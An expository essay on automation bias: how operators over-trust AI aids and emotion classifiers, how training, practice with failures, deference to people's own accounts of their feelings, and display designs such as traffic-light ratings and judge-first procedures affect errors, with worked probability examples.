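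Another experiment suggests that training people on one kind of failure can leave them very vulnerable to another. In a process-control simulation, 45 people trained for three and a half hours with one of three versions of an automatic repair system. One version was fully reliable, another detected faults but sometimes misdiagnosed them, and the third sometimes failed to detect them. A week later, everyone worked for three hours and encountered both a wrong diagnosis and a missed fault. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they encountered the wrong diagnosis. One plausible explanation is that the training gave them good reason to trust the diagnoses, because whenever the system had reported a fault, it had diagnosed it correctly.

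In the same experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more operator errors than missed faults did. In another simulation, researchers let people grow dependent on an aid that was always right, then either withdrew its help or made it give a wrong answer. Withdrawing the help slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate, but the wrong answer reduced their accuracy much more. If an employer has time to practice only one kind of failure, wrong labels are the better choice, at least where acting on a false label does as much harm as overlooking a real problem. A clinic that screens for depression might do better to practice with missed cases.

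### How long the lesson lasts

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) followed the effect of a single failure through a working session. Eighty-eight engineering students learned to diagnose faults in the capsule by hand and had to pass a 45-minute test to continue. They then heard that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always check its diagnoses. During the session, the aid gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis, before this run, was also wrong.

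| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Seeing one wrong diagnosis at the start cut the later error rate by more than three quarters. This time, the earlier and later failures were of the same kind, which fits the idea that people learn about one function at a time. Most of the difference comes from students who saw only 5 correct diagnoses in between. Among those who saw 20, 3 people made the error in one group and 2 in the other, which is too few to tell whether the protection was wearing off.

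The records of what students checked give a better idea of how long the effect lasted. Over the 20 correct diagnoses, which took two hours, students who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap showed no sign of shrinking. They did not take measurably longer to decide. The trust they reported in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to roughly its original level, but even then they were still checking the aid more thoroughly than the others. An employer who judged a training course by asking interviewers how much they trusted the software might therefore conclude that the course's effect had worn off when it had not.

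Reichenbach and colleagues also stopped the simulation right after the final diagnosis and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the readings, but four of those five could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Three of the four remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when it had been far too low. The fifth student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all of their readings. This suggests that most of the students who checked everything and still went wrong had not taken in the numbers, which mouse clicks alone could not show. Teaching interviewers only to ask a candidate how she was feeling would not be enough if they did not listen to her answer. Requiring them to write it down before going on might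 do more.

The early failure happened at the start of the same working session, on the same equipment, and everyone who completed the study received a financial reward. An interviewer, by contrast, may take a course in the spring and have to apply it in the autumn. In the experiment with a week between training and test, the groups began the three-hour test with different levels of trust, depending on what they had experienced in training, but the differences disappeared during the test. This does not prove that the training had stopped working, because Reichenbach and colleagues found that checking can outlast a change in trust. But neither experiment covers a gap as long as the months between refresher courses.

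Even without an early failure, only 20.4% of these students followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with about 74% in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. All the students in both experiments had heard a warning. Those in the later experiment also opened 92% of the relevant readings, compared with 60% in the earlier one. One difference was the later experiment's entry test, which admitted only people who could diagnose faults competently without the aid. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in other ways, including what the aid did once the student had confirmed a diagnosis. But skill at the underlying task might protect people more than any lesson about automation. An employer could not easily set a similar test for recognising anger, because there is often no known right answer.

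### Teaching people about automation bias by name

Skitka's report to NASA includes a second flight-simulation experiment, in which some participants learned about automation bias itself. It involved 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. They flew four simulated flights, during which the aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six times. As in the first experiment, everyone was told that only the gauges and map were perfectly reliable.

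The training came in three versions. The first mentioned that students could check the aid's instructions against the gauges. The second told them they had to check. The third gave the same instruction and also explained that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid both.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
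| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

Students who received the explanation made about a third fewer commission errors than those who received the ordinary training. The explanation had no detectable effect on omission errors. On average, students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whichever training they had received.

Skitka reports that the group with the explanation did better than both of the others. The published averages support its advantage over the first group, but not clearly over the second. If the 96 crews were split evenly, 32 received each version of the training. Given how widely scores varied, the gap of 1.25 errors between the first and third versions is about three times its standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. The gap of 0.72 between the second and third is only about one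 and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily account for it. Only this second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, because both groups were ordered to check. The full package probably helped, but it is unclear whether it helped because students understood automation bias or because an order and an explanation together were harder to ignore than either alone.

Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, and it made no difference. The word appeared on correct and incorrect instructions alike, so it didn't help Skitka's students decide which ones to check. Adding a co-pilot to help monitor the instruments made no difference either, though the co-pilots also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to work through. An employer who adds a line such as "remember to check this result" beneath the label, or puts a second interviewer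 in the room, should not assume that either will reduce commission errors.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the experiment, also concluded that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Ten years later, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review that presented the attention model, was much more pessimistic, stating that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency.

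The review's claim that training does not prevent automation bias is compatible with these experiments if "prevent" means eliminate. Students who had just heard an explanation of commission errors, from an experimenter who had told them to check everything, still followed an average of 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions. In the capsule experiments, two of the 44 students who had met an early wrong diagnosis followed the next wrong one. But the experiments would contradict a claim that training achieves nothing. Manzey, who co-wrote the review, also worked on the capsule experiments in which a practice failure reduced errors. Reducing errors by a third could matter a great deal to the candidates spared, but it would not justify treating a trained interviewer as a reliable safety check.

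The attention model may explain why the explanation reduced one kind of error and not the other. A wrong instruction appears on the screen at a particular moment, and anyone who remembers the lesson can respond by checking a gauge. When the aid misses an event, nothing appears, so a student must watch the gauges throughout the flight to catch it. Steering with a joystick at the same time makes this harder to sustain, whatever the student has learned. Practice with missed faults did improve this kind of monitoring in the capsule, but it did not change commission errors. An employer might therefore use an explanation and practice with false labels to address commission errors, along with practice on missed cases to address omission errors. The experiments here tested these parts separately, so the benefit of combining them is a guess.

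The explanation also came immediately before the flights, so students received their first wrong instruction within minutes of hearing about commission errors. This is about as favourable a test as the lesson could get.

### Courses in AI literacy

Most organisations that train staff to work with AI offer something broader than practice with one system's failures. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports the best-known trial of people with such training. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).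 Half of the doctors, chosen at random, were given ChatGPT's own recommendations, which were free of errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

Three doctors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. They gave credit for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the other group averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. For the single most likely diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

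These averages cover all six patients, although the advice was wrong for only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on patients with wrong advice averaged about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among doctors who read the advice, because consulting it was optional and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. But an assistant that is wrong about half of all patients would not stay in use for long. If wrong advice lowered scores by 28 points each time but affected only one patient in 20, the average loss would be 1.4 points. The loss from each error might then be larger, because people tend to check a more reliable system less.

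The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice. It does not show what the training achieved, because every participant had taken the course and the researchers randomly assigned only the errors. The trained doctors lost 14 points. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 in the same test, the course prevented nearly half of the damage. If they would also have lost 14, it had no effect. If they would have lost only 8, the course made doctors do worse, perhaps because it made them more comfortable with the software.

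Other trials also lack a comparison group of untrained doctors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* examines whether access to a language model improves diagnosis, and all 60 doctors in the trial had AI training. A later trial of a behavioural nudge enrolled 72 doctors, all of them AI-trained. Such trials can help a hospital decide whether to give trained staff access to the software, but not whether to pay for the training.

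A single lecture does not make medical students better at telling good AI influence from bad. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) taught 185 second-year students about the capabilities and limits of AI, then gave them a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, ranked them again, and rated how much the chatbot had influenced them. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. The weakest students gained most, which is partly to be expected on any second attempt because low scorers have more room to improve.

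Students whose answers had improved and students whose answers had got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed. They could evidently tell that it had influenced them, but not whether it had made their answers better or worse. This is a problem for any course that teaches operators to notice when a system is influencing them. An interviewer might notice that the label "angry" has changed his view of the candidate and take this as proof that the software has drawn his attention to something he had missed. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such exercises with a discussion led by teachers, who can tell students which changes were improvements. They had no group without the lecture, so we cannot tell from their results what the lecture contributed.

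A comparison with untrained people should also count both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, because training can add under-reliance, as the warning in the photograph experiment did. If a hospital trial tested doctors only on cases with wrong advice, a course that taught them to always ignore the software would look like a complete success.

An employer could avoid these problems with little effort. It could choose at random which interviewers take the course this month and which take it next month. Before the second group takes the course, it could show both groups the same recordings, some with correct labels and some with wrong ones. Each interviewer would judge every recording before and after seeing its label, and the employer could then compare over-reliance and under-reliance in the two groups. Repeating the test a few months later would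 show whether any effect had lasted, but the employer would need to delay the course further for some of the second group to keep an untrained group for comparison.

### Practising good habits

Trainers can also have people practise the desired behaviour, instead of explaining it or staging failures. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (2025), Patton, Clegg and colleagues had people judge ship movements with help from a machine-learning aid. At first, participants had to collect a lot of evidence before deciding and use the aid often. Then the researchers let them choose for themselves.

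Once they had the choice, participants collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required. This was a drift towards under-reliance, because the aid was helpful and the researchers wanted them to use it more. Participants still performed better than they did on trials without the aid, but some of that gain may have come from the aid itself and not from the training. Comparing them with a group that had the aid without the practice would have separated the two effects.

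Interviewers might behave in the same way. A course could require them to ask every candidate the classifier labels "angry" what is on her mind, and to hear her answer before rating her. Back at work, with eight candidates to see by five o'clock, they would probably ask less often. An employer who wants the question asked every time may have to keep requiring it.

To the extent that training worked in the simulations, it did so by getting people to check gauges and readings they could trust. The interviewer's most direct way to check a label is to ask the candidate. Practice with false labels could teach him to ask more often, but he would still have to decide how much to believe her answer.

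## Deferring to what the person says

The candidate has a big advantage over the classifier because the feelings are her own, but she may forget, misjudge or hide them. The safeguard requires the interviewer to accept her answer anyway, so it reduces errors only if her answer is usually better evidence than the label. That depends on what the label attributes to her and what she would lose by answering honestly.

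### Comparing a classifier with people's diaries

In *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022) compared software's readings of people's emotions with the people's own reports during ordinary office work. Fifteen people at a large technology company, most of them in research jobs, worked for a day with a webcam on top of their monitor. Software analysed their faces and gave a probability for each of seven emotions, with the remaining probability counted as "neutral". About every half hour, the participants noted in a diary how they felt.

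They wrote 331 entries. For 215 of these, the researchers also had output from the software. At other times, people had forgotten an entry or were working away from their desks. To compare the two, the researchers reduced both to positive, negative or neutral, counting happiness and surprise as positive and the other five emotions as negative. The software's strongest emotion matched the diary in 35.4% of cases. Picking one of the three categories at random would have matched it in about 33%.

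Part of the problem was that people's faces show little emotion when they look at a screen. For 11 of the 15 participants, "neutral" had the highest probability all day. When the researchers set "neutral" aside, the strongest remaining emotion was usually a negative one, although the diary entries were split fairly evenly among the three categories. The most common mistake was classifying people as neutral or negative when they had written that they felt good.

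Kaur and colleagues then tried to improve the match by counting only spikes (moments when an emotion rose well above the person's usual level) and ignoring emotions that the software had detected in that person nearly all day. This raised agreement only to 36.3%. They also knew from interviews that the software tended to give negative labels to people who were absorbed in their work and felt good about it. So they added a rule that changed a negative or neutral label to positive if someone was typing or clicking more than usual and leaning towards the screen. Agreement rose to 58.6%, the best they achieved.

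The researchers tested the rule on the same 15 people they derived it from, so agreement would probably be lower for anyone else. Applying the rule to the strongest emotion instead of to spikes lowered agreement from 35.4% to 30.2%. All these figures concern only whether a feeling was good, bad or neither. Labelling a feeling "angry" is harder because it also requires distinguishing anger from sadness and fear.

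One participant's experience was very like the candidate's. The software often labelled this person angry. The participant explained that they were short and sat far back from the monitor, so they always looked up at it with their eyes near the top of their sockets. Friends had also said that they looked angry at work, so the software had described the face much as a human observer would, and a better reader of expressions would have made the same mistake. The software also labelled another participant's yawns as "surprise". Both participants could explain the error in one sentence.

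### How loosely faces follow feelings

Fifteen people on a single day are a small sample, but larger reviews of psychological research support the result. Kaur and colleagues summarise two of them. Durán and colleagues examined studies of whether facial expressions occur with the emotions they supposedly express, and found a weak connection. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on adults in different cultures, infants and children, and people blind from birth. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, quotes their conclusion that expressions are "considerably more variable and dependent on context" than the theory behind most face-reading software allows.

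A classifier that infers anger from scowling will miss people's anger if they often feel angry without scowling. It will also label people as angry when they are not if they scowl because they are concentrating or short-sighted, and this is the error that harms the candidate.

Gratch's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* lists social reasons for the mismatch between faces and feelings, and several apply to a job interview. People hide or exaggerate expressions to make a good impression. People with little power tend to be more expressive and more likely to mimic others. Some research also suggests that faces match feelings better among friends than among strangers. A candidate wants to impress a stranger who has power over her, so her smile may be polite or may mimic the interviewer's. Speech can also mislead software that analyses single frames, because a mouth saying "cheese"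 looks like a smile.

Developers nevertheless report high accuracy, usually because of what they count as the right answer. In *Facial Emotion Recognition of 16 Distinct Emotions From Smartphone Videos*, Keinert, Pistrosch and colleagues (2025) used 14,412 selfie-style videos in which 63 people displayed emotions during a stress-reduction exercise. Their best model separated positive from negative emotions with an average success rate of 92.9%, slightly better than human observers, at 91.0%. It was less accurate at naming the particular emotion, at 59% to 90%, compared with 87% to nearly 100% for the observers. But the task was to recognise the emotion on display, which a model can do without detecting what anyone feels.

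The software in the office study also had a good record, with about 87% accuracy by its developers' measure. It had learned to label pictures of faces from labels that crowd workers gave, which is a different task from the one an employer would probably want it for. Its poor agreement with the diaries therefore does not mean that it was defective.

Keinert and colleagues also cite an experiment in which commercial software recognised 69.8% of posed expressions but only 45.5% of spontaneous ones. Human observers did slightly worse on both, at 62.0% and 39.4%. So an interviewer who doubts the label "angry" cannot settle it by looking harder at the candidate's face, because he is reading the same ambiguous signal. He needs a different kind of evidence, and the easiest way to get it is to ask her.

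Bodily signals may be no better than faces at revealing feelings. Researchers compared stress readings from a Garmin wristband with nearly 800 university students' own reports of stress. They found "very weak to no associations" for most of the students, according to The Star's *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds* (2025). In an account from Leiden University (2025), one of the researchers questions whether data from wearable devices should be called objective, and recommends adding self-reports.

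A mismatch does not prove that the device is wrong. A wristband could correctly detect a racing heart in a student who is excited about a concert, and the student could correctly report no stress. The device's only error would be labelling the racing heart "stress". Some students may also have been under strain without recognising it.

### Where self-reports go wrong

Kaur and colleagues insist that the diaries were not ground truth either. When they showed one participant several spikes of surprise in the data, the participant remembered finding a research paper so relevant that it changed the whole project. The participant had forgotten this and left it out of the diary. Another participant's data showed spikes of happiness after an excellent meeting that the diary did not mention. In both cases, the software had detected something real that the person had not reported.

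These were failures of memory over half an hour or more, and they matter less when someone is asked about the present moment. A candidate who answers "I was concentrating" is describing what she felt a few seconds ago. An employee filling in a questionnaire about her stress over the past month has to remember much more, so an employer should trust her answer less than the candidate's.

Some people also find it hard to name what they feel, as several of Kaur and colleagues' participants sometimes did. A person with alexithymia may sincerely say "I'm fine" and be wrong. This weakens the case for deferring to what they say, but it doesn't make the classifier's label more reliable, because their face may also express their feelings in unusual ways.

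Pressure from an employer is a more serious problem for the safeguard. The office workers kept honest diaries, as far as anyone knows, but nothing depended on what they wrote. Those who liked the idea of using such a tool to track their own moods did not want to share the data with any organisation. One participant, worried about surveillance, said they would not install it unless they alone could see its records. People who considered using stress trackers had a related worry, that the system would pressure them not to feel a certain way (Hollis, 2018, *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’*). If a company praises teams for low stress scores, an exhausted employee has a reason to say she is coping.

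Prégent describes how early developers of the technology worried that people could hide their true feelings, so they favoured theories that implied those feelings could still be detected. An employer may have bought the software for that purpose. It would then be strange to tell interviewers to believe whatever candidates say about their feelings, and managers might quietly discourage them from doing so. It is doubtful that the software can detect hidden feelings anyway, since someone who wants to hide anger can usually smile as well as deny it.

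### Feelings, identity and facts that others can check

How much the interviewer should defer also depends on the kind of claim. If an emotion is a felt experience, as one theory holds, the candidate has more authority about her anger than any observer can, even though she can be insincere or confused about it. The same is true of some questions of identity. If software classifies a woman's face as male, she does not need to produce evidence against it, because a camera can't measure her gender identity more accurately than she can state it.

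"Who she is" can also mean whether she is the person she claims to be. An exam board, for example, may use face recognition to check that the person at the keyboard is the one who registered. An impostor would readily give the registered candidate's name, so an identity document is better evidence than anyone's word. A course that told operators to defer on "identity" without separating these two meanings would be dangerous.

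Conduct can likewise be checked independently. A student knows whether she looked at hidden notes, but an invigilator or anyone who watches the recording might know too. Her denial is also weak evidence, because guilty and innocent students would both deny cheating. If 95% of students who cheat deny it, and so do 99% of those who don't, a denial lowers the odds that she cheated by only about 4%. The proctor therefore knows little more than he did before he asked. If the software's flag was weak evidence, he should look for better evidence instead of treating her denial as a confession.

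Lie detection is the extreme case. Honest people and liars both say they are telling the truth, so deferring to them would make the software useless. Ignoring the software may be right if nobody has shown that it works, but the reason would be its lack of validity. An operator who had learned only to respect people's authority over their feelings would ignore it for the wrong reason.

Drowsiness may impair a driver's judgment of her own alertness, so she can sincerely say she is awake and still be unfit to drive. An alarm that she can turn off by pressing a button marked "I'm awake" would fail when she most needs it.

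Suicide risk combines several of these difficulties. A patient is the authority on whether she is in despair, but a clinician also wants to know what she may do next week, which she may not know herself. She may also deny having suicidal thoughts because she is ashamed or afraid that the hospital will detain her. Gratch notes that algorithms have detected the risk of depression or suicide from expressions in clinical interviews, and attributes this to developers training and using them in the same kind of setting. Clinicians should therefore defer more to an admission than to a denial. They could reasonably act on an admission even if the software detected no risk, and keep asking questions after a denial if it did.

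### Combining an output with a denial

A calculation with invented figures shows how strong a denial can be as evidence. Suppose a company uses software to identify stressed employees, and 20% of its employees are stressed. The software flags 70% of the stressed employees (its sensitivity) and clears 70% of the others (its specificity). When asked directly, 80% of the stressed employees say they are stressed, and 95% of the others say they are not. To measure these last two rates, the company would need a third way to establish who is stressed, such as a confidential conversation with a psychologist.

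If the software says "stressed" and the employee denies it, the probability that she is stressed is

(0.20 × 0.70 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.028 / 0.256 = 0.109

or about 11%. The software alone would have put it at 37%. Her denial brings it down to well below the 20% that applied before anyone had measured or asked anything.

Now suppose employees fear what the company will do with their answers, so only 30% of the stressed ones admit it. The share who deny their stress rises from 0.20 to 0.70, and the probability of stress after a denial becomes 0.098 / 0.326, or about 30%. A denial now lowers the probability only from 37% to 30%, which is still above the original 20%. The table gives every combination for 1,000 employees.

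| Software | Employee | Stressed / not stressed, no fear | Probability of stress | Stressed / not stressed, with fear | Probability of stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed | Admits it | 112 / 12 | 90% | 42 / 12 | 78% |
| Stressed | Denies it | 28 / 228 | 11% | 98 / 228 | 30% |
| Not stressed | Claims it | 48 / 28 | 63% | 18 / 28 | 39% |
| Not stressed | Denies it | 12 / 532 | 2% | 42 / 532 | 7% |

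Of the 256 flagged employees who denied being stressed, a manager who always accepted denials would be wrong about 28, and one who always believed the software would be wrong about 228. If fear led most stressed employees to conceal their stress, 326 flagged employees would deny it. Accepting their denials would then be wrong in 98 cases, and believing the software would still be wrong in 228. The denial remains the better guide even then, because the software raises so many false alarms.

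The 39% in the table is probably too low because it assumes that 5% of unstressed employees claim to be stressed even when they are afraid to say so. Fear would discourage false claims as well as true ones. If only 1% made a false claim, the probability would be 76%. An admission that could harm the person making it deserves more belief than a denial that protects her, which supports treating the two answers differently.

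The same reasoning applies to the candidate in the earlier illustration, where a displayed score of 90% for anger meant a chance of about 8% that she felt angry. Suppose that 90% of angry candidates would deny being angry, as would 99% of the others. Her denial then lowers the chance only from 8% to 7%. The interviewer should still carry on as if she were not angry, though he has learned almost nothing from her answer. Deference gives the right result in this case mainly because the label was such poor evidence to begin with.

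### What a missed case costs

A probability of 11% does not tell a manager what to do. That also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let M be the harm of doing nothing for a stressed employee, and F the harm of acting on a false alarm. Acting is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability that she is stressed. At 11%, this requires a missed case to be more than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. At 30%, it need only be more than about 2.3 times as bad. If the company thinks that missing a stressed employee is five times as bad, it should accept the denial where people can speak freely and follow up on it where they are afraid.

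F depends on what the company does. Sending every flagged employee a leaflet about a confidential counselling service does very little harm to those who don't need it, so it may be worthwhile even at 11%. Telling an employee's manager that she is stressed, or taking her off an important project, could harm her a great deal. The manager can consistently accept her word for one purpose and not for the other. In the interview, where acting on the label means rejecting someone for anger she probably doesn't feel, F is large and the benefit is doubtful.

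Overriding people also does harm that the formula leaves out. If employees learn that the company acts on the software's result even after they deny it, they may conclude that their answers do not matter or that they should be more guarded. The share who admit to stress would then fall, and the company's own policy would have made employees' denials less trustworthy.

### When the two sources are not independent

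The calculation also assumes that the software and the employee make their mistakes independently. Stressed employees must be equally likely to deny being stressed whether or not the software flags them, and the same must be true of unstressed employees.

Concealment can break the independence assumption. Without fear, 40 of the 200 stressed employees deny being stressed, and the software would flag 70% of them, or 28, if independence held. If those 40 also control their faces, it might flag only 40% of them, or 16. The chance that a flagged employee who denies stress is stressed would then be 16 out of 244, or about 7% instead of 11%. If the 40 instead do not recognise their own stress but show it plainly, the software might flag 36 of them, and the chance would be about 14%.

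These changes are modest. A greater threat to independence is that the employee may see the result before she answers.

### People who adopt a device's account of their feelings

Hollis, Pekurovsky and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, gave 64 people feedback from a sensor that measured skin conductance, which changes with sweating. The researchers told some participants that the system detected when they were "alert and engaged", told others that it detected when they were "stressed", and gave a third group no interpretation. These descriptions significantly changed the emotions that people perceived in themselves. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their feelings that they lacked.

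Many participants tried to test the system but deferred to it anyway. An earlier pilot study, reported in *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018), suggests how this can happen. Twelve people wrote about three events that had affected them emotionally, while a gauge on the screen supposedly measured how positive or negative their writing was. The gauge moved at random with each word of more than four letters, but participants' median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, "slightly accurate".

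Participants typed happy words to see whether the needle would rise, and noticed the times when it did. When the reading didn't match their own view, some made excuses for it, such as not having written enough. One participant's gauge showed a much more negative mood than they saw in their own text. They explained that the week had been emotionally hard, so the random reading seemed perceptive to them even though they had mostly written about minor problems.

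The pilot had 12 volunteers, four of whom tried out changing versions of the system, so it cannot show how common this is. Explaining the software does not reliably help either. A follow-up study, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), found that an explanation helped people who had no idea how the system worked, but it could draw attention to flaws and so undermine the confidence of people who already had a theory.

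The office study contains a possible example with real software. The day after keeping their diaries, participants compared charts of the output with their own entries and judged 183 of the 215 points (85%) to be accurate. Yet only about 76 points had matched the diary even on whether the feeling was good, bad or neutral. So people accepted at least 107 points at which the software's strongest emotion contradicted what they had written the day before. The charts may have persuaded them. But they were also judging whether the software had correctly described their facial movements and computer activity, and someone can agree that she looked angry without believing that she was. Kaur and colleagues add that participants had expected the software to do badly, which may have made them generous.

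Other evidence suggests that people resist such feedback. The Dutch news site IO+ reports an experiment by a researcher named Kersten in which about 120 people saw a graph of their stress that was sometimes wrong. They relied much more on their own judgement than on the graph. These results may differ because of how sure people were of their feelings beforehand. Skin conductance rises with both excitement and worry, so a word such as "stressed" can settle how someone interprets a vague feeling, but it has less influence on someone who already knows that she is calm.

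A device can also change the feeling itself. *EmotionCheck* (Costa, Adams and colleagues, 2017) describes a 67-person experiment with a wristband that imitated a heartbeat through gentle vibrations. A false, slow heartbeat helped participants control their anxiety. If they had then reported feeling calmer, the report would have been true, even though a false signal had produced the calm. A stress tracker that wrongly shows "stressed" might cause stress and so make its own reading true.

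Either effect undermines the self-report as a check on the classifier. Suppose that seeing the word "stressed" before they answer raises the share of flagged but unstressed employees who agree with the software from 5% to 20%. In the example without fear, the number of unstressed employees who confirm a flag rises from 12 to 48, and the probability that a flagged employee who agrees is stressed falls from 90% to 70%. A manager who did not know about this influence would take an employee's agreement as strong confirmation, even though the label may have prompted it.

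### When and how to ask

The person classified should therefore describe her feelings before she sees the output. Someone using a stress tracker on herself, for example, could note how she feels before looking at the reading. The order matters for tools that combine automated emotion recognition with self-reports, such as EmotionStream (Chandrasekaran et al., 2025), which is meant to help people reflect on their moods. If the automated result comes first, the self-report may repeat it.

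The interviewer can give the label away without showing it. If he says, "You seem angry. Is something wrong?", he reveals his suspicion and invites the candidate to defend herself. He can avoid both problems by asking, "How are you finding these questions?" He should ask every candidate this, because one who hears it only after frowning may guess that the software has reported something. If the aim is to help employees rather than select them, a counsellor with no influence over their careers could ask instead of their manager. This would address the fear that made a denial less reliable in the stress example.

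Interviewers would also need to learn when to defer to a candidate's account of her own feelings. The simulator experiments described above offer little guidance on teaching this, because they trained people to check an aid against instruments. Candidates, unlike instruments, may have reason to hide what they feel, and asking them about it can be embarrassing. An employer will also rarely know how often candidates tell the truth about their feelings.

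An interviewer doesn't need to know this to follow a rule of always accepting what people say about their feelings. The rule is easy to teach, and in the examples here it leads to far fewer mistakes than trusting the software. But if the screen has shown "angry, 82%" since the candidate sat down, the interviewer sees the score before he can ask her how she feels, and he may hear "I was concentrating" as an excuse.

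## Changing the display or the procedure instead of the operator

Training protects the candidate only if the interviewer remembers it when the screen labels the candidate "angry". An employer could instead change what the screen shows, or when it shows it, to rely less on the interviewer's memory. Skitka's "Verify" prompt was one such change, and it had no effect. Later designs have worked better, though most of the evidence comes from medicine and online experiments, and little of it involves judging people.

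### A second opinion beside the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a display that rates each piece of advice. All 72 doctors in the trial had trained in using language models. Each worked through six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

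One randomly chosen group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, which was meant to set realistic expectations, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.

The trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes how the light was to work. Its colour depends on the average of three language models' confidence ratings for the recommendation (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is between that figure and 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red. The usual safety warning appears even when the light is green.

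Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor belonged to. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or nearly twice the estimate. The score covers all six cases, so it already includes any harm from doubting correct recommendations. If the cues made no difference on the three cases with correct recommendations, they added an average of about 15 points on the other three.

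The light may have helped by prompting doctors to read doubtful recommendations more carefully, as a nudge should. It also gave them information they could use without examining the case more closely, because a red light meant that the rating models had marked the recommendation as doubtful. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a third group whose lights changed colour at random, drawing attention without giving information. Skitka's "Verify" prompt came close to such a test because it appeared beside both right and wrong instructions. It did not help, which suggests that the information from the light mattered, although flying a simulator and diagnosing patients are very different tasks.

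Dividing the 7.6 points by the 14.0 that doctors lost to wrong advice in the 2025 trial does not give the share of the loss that the cues prevent. That trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared doctors who received errors with doctors who received none, whereas both groups in the nudge trial received errors. The trials also used different versions of ChatGPT. Only a trial that included a third group with error-free advice could measure that share.

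Two features of the trial probably made the light more useful than it would be in a clinic. First, the researchers planted the errors, so a rating model could detect that a recommendation differed from its own assessment of the case. When ChatGPT itself makes the error, one of the three raters is the model that made it, and the other two may be prone to the same error. Second, half of the recommendations were wrong, and a red light is less reliable when errors are rarer. If the light turned red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, about 89% of red lights would be justified when half of the recommendations were wrong. If 5% were wrong, 1,000 recommendations would produce 40 justified red lights and 95 false alarms. Only about 30% of red lights would then be justified, and doctors might start to ignore them.

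In an interview, three other face-reading programs could rate the label "angry". But if they all learned from observers' labels, they would probably all mistake a candidate's frown of concentration for anger, and the interviewer would see a green light for a wrong label.

### Answering first, waiting, or having to ask

Judge-first designs hold back the classifier's output until the operator has recorded a view. An interviewer who has already written down "calm", for example, can compare that judgment with the label when it appears. Psychologists call procedures that make people think before they can accept an answer cognitive forcing functions.

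*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments, including one by Buçinca and colleagues that compared three forcing functions. Participants either answered before seeing the system's suggestion and could then revise their answer, had to wait for the suggestion, or saw it only if they asked. Two more groups saw the suggestion immediately, with either an explanation or a statement of its uncertainty. All of these designs worked about equally well when the suggestion was right, but people with a forcing function followed wrong suggestions significantly less often.

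Participants also found the forcing functions more demanding and preferred the simpler displays. They tended to perform worst with the designs they rated highest, so an employer who let interviewers vote on the software's settings would probably lose the protection.

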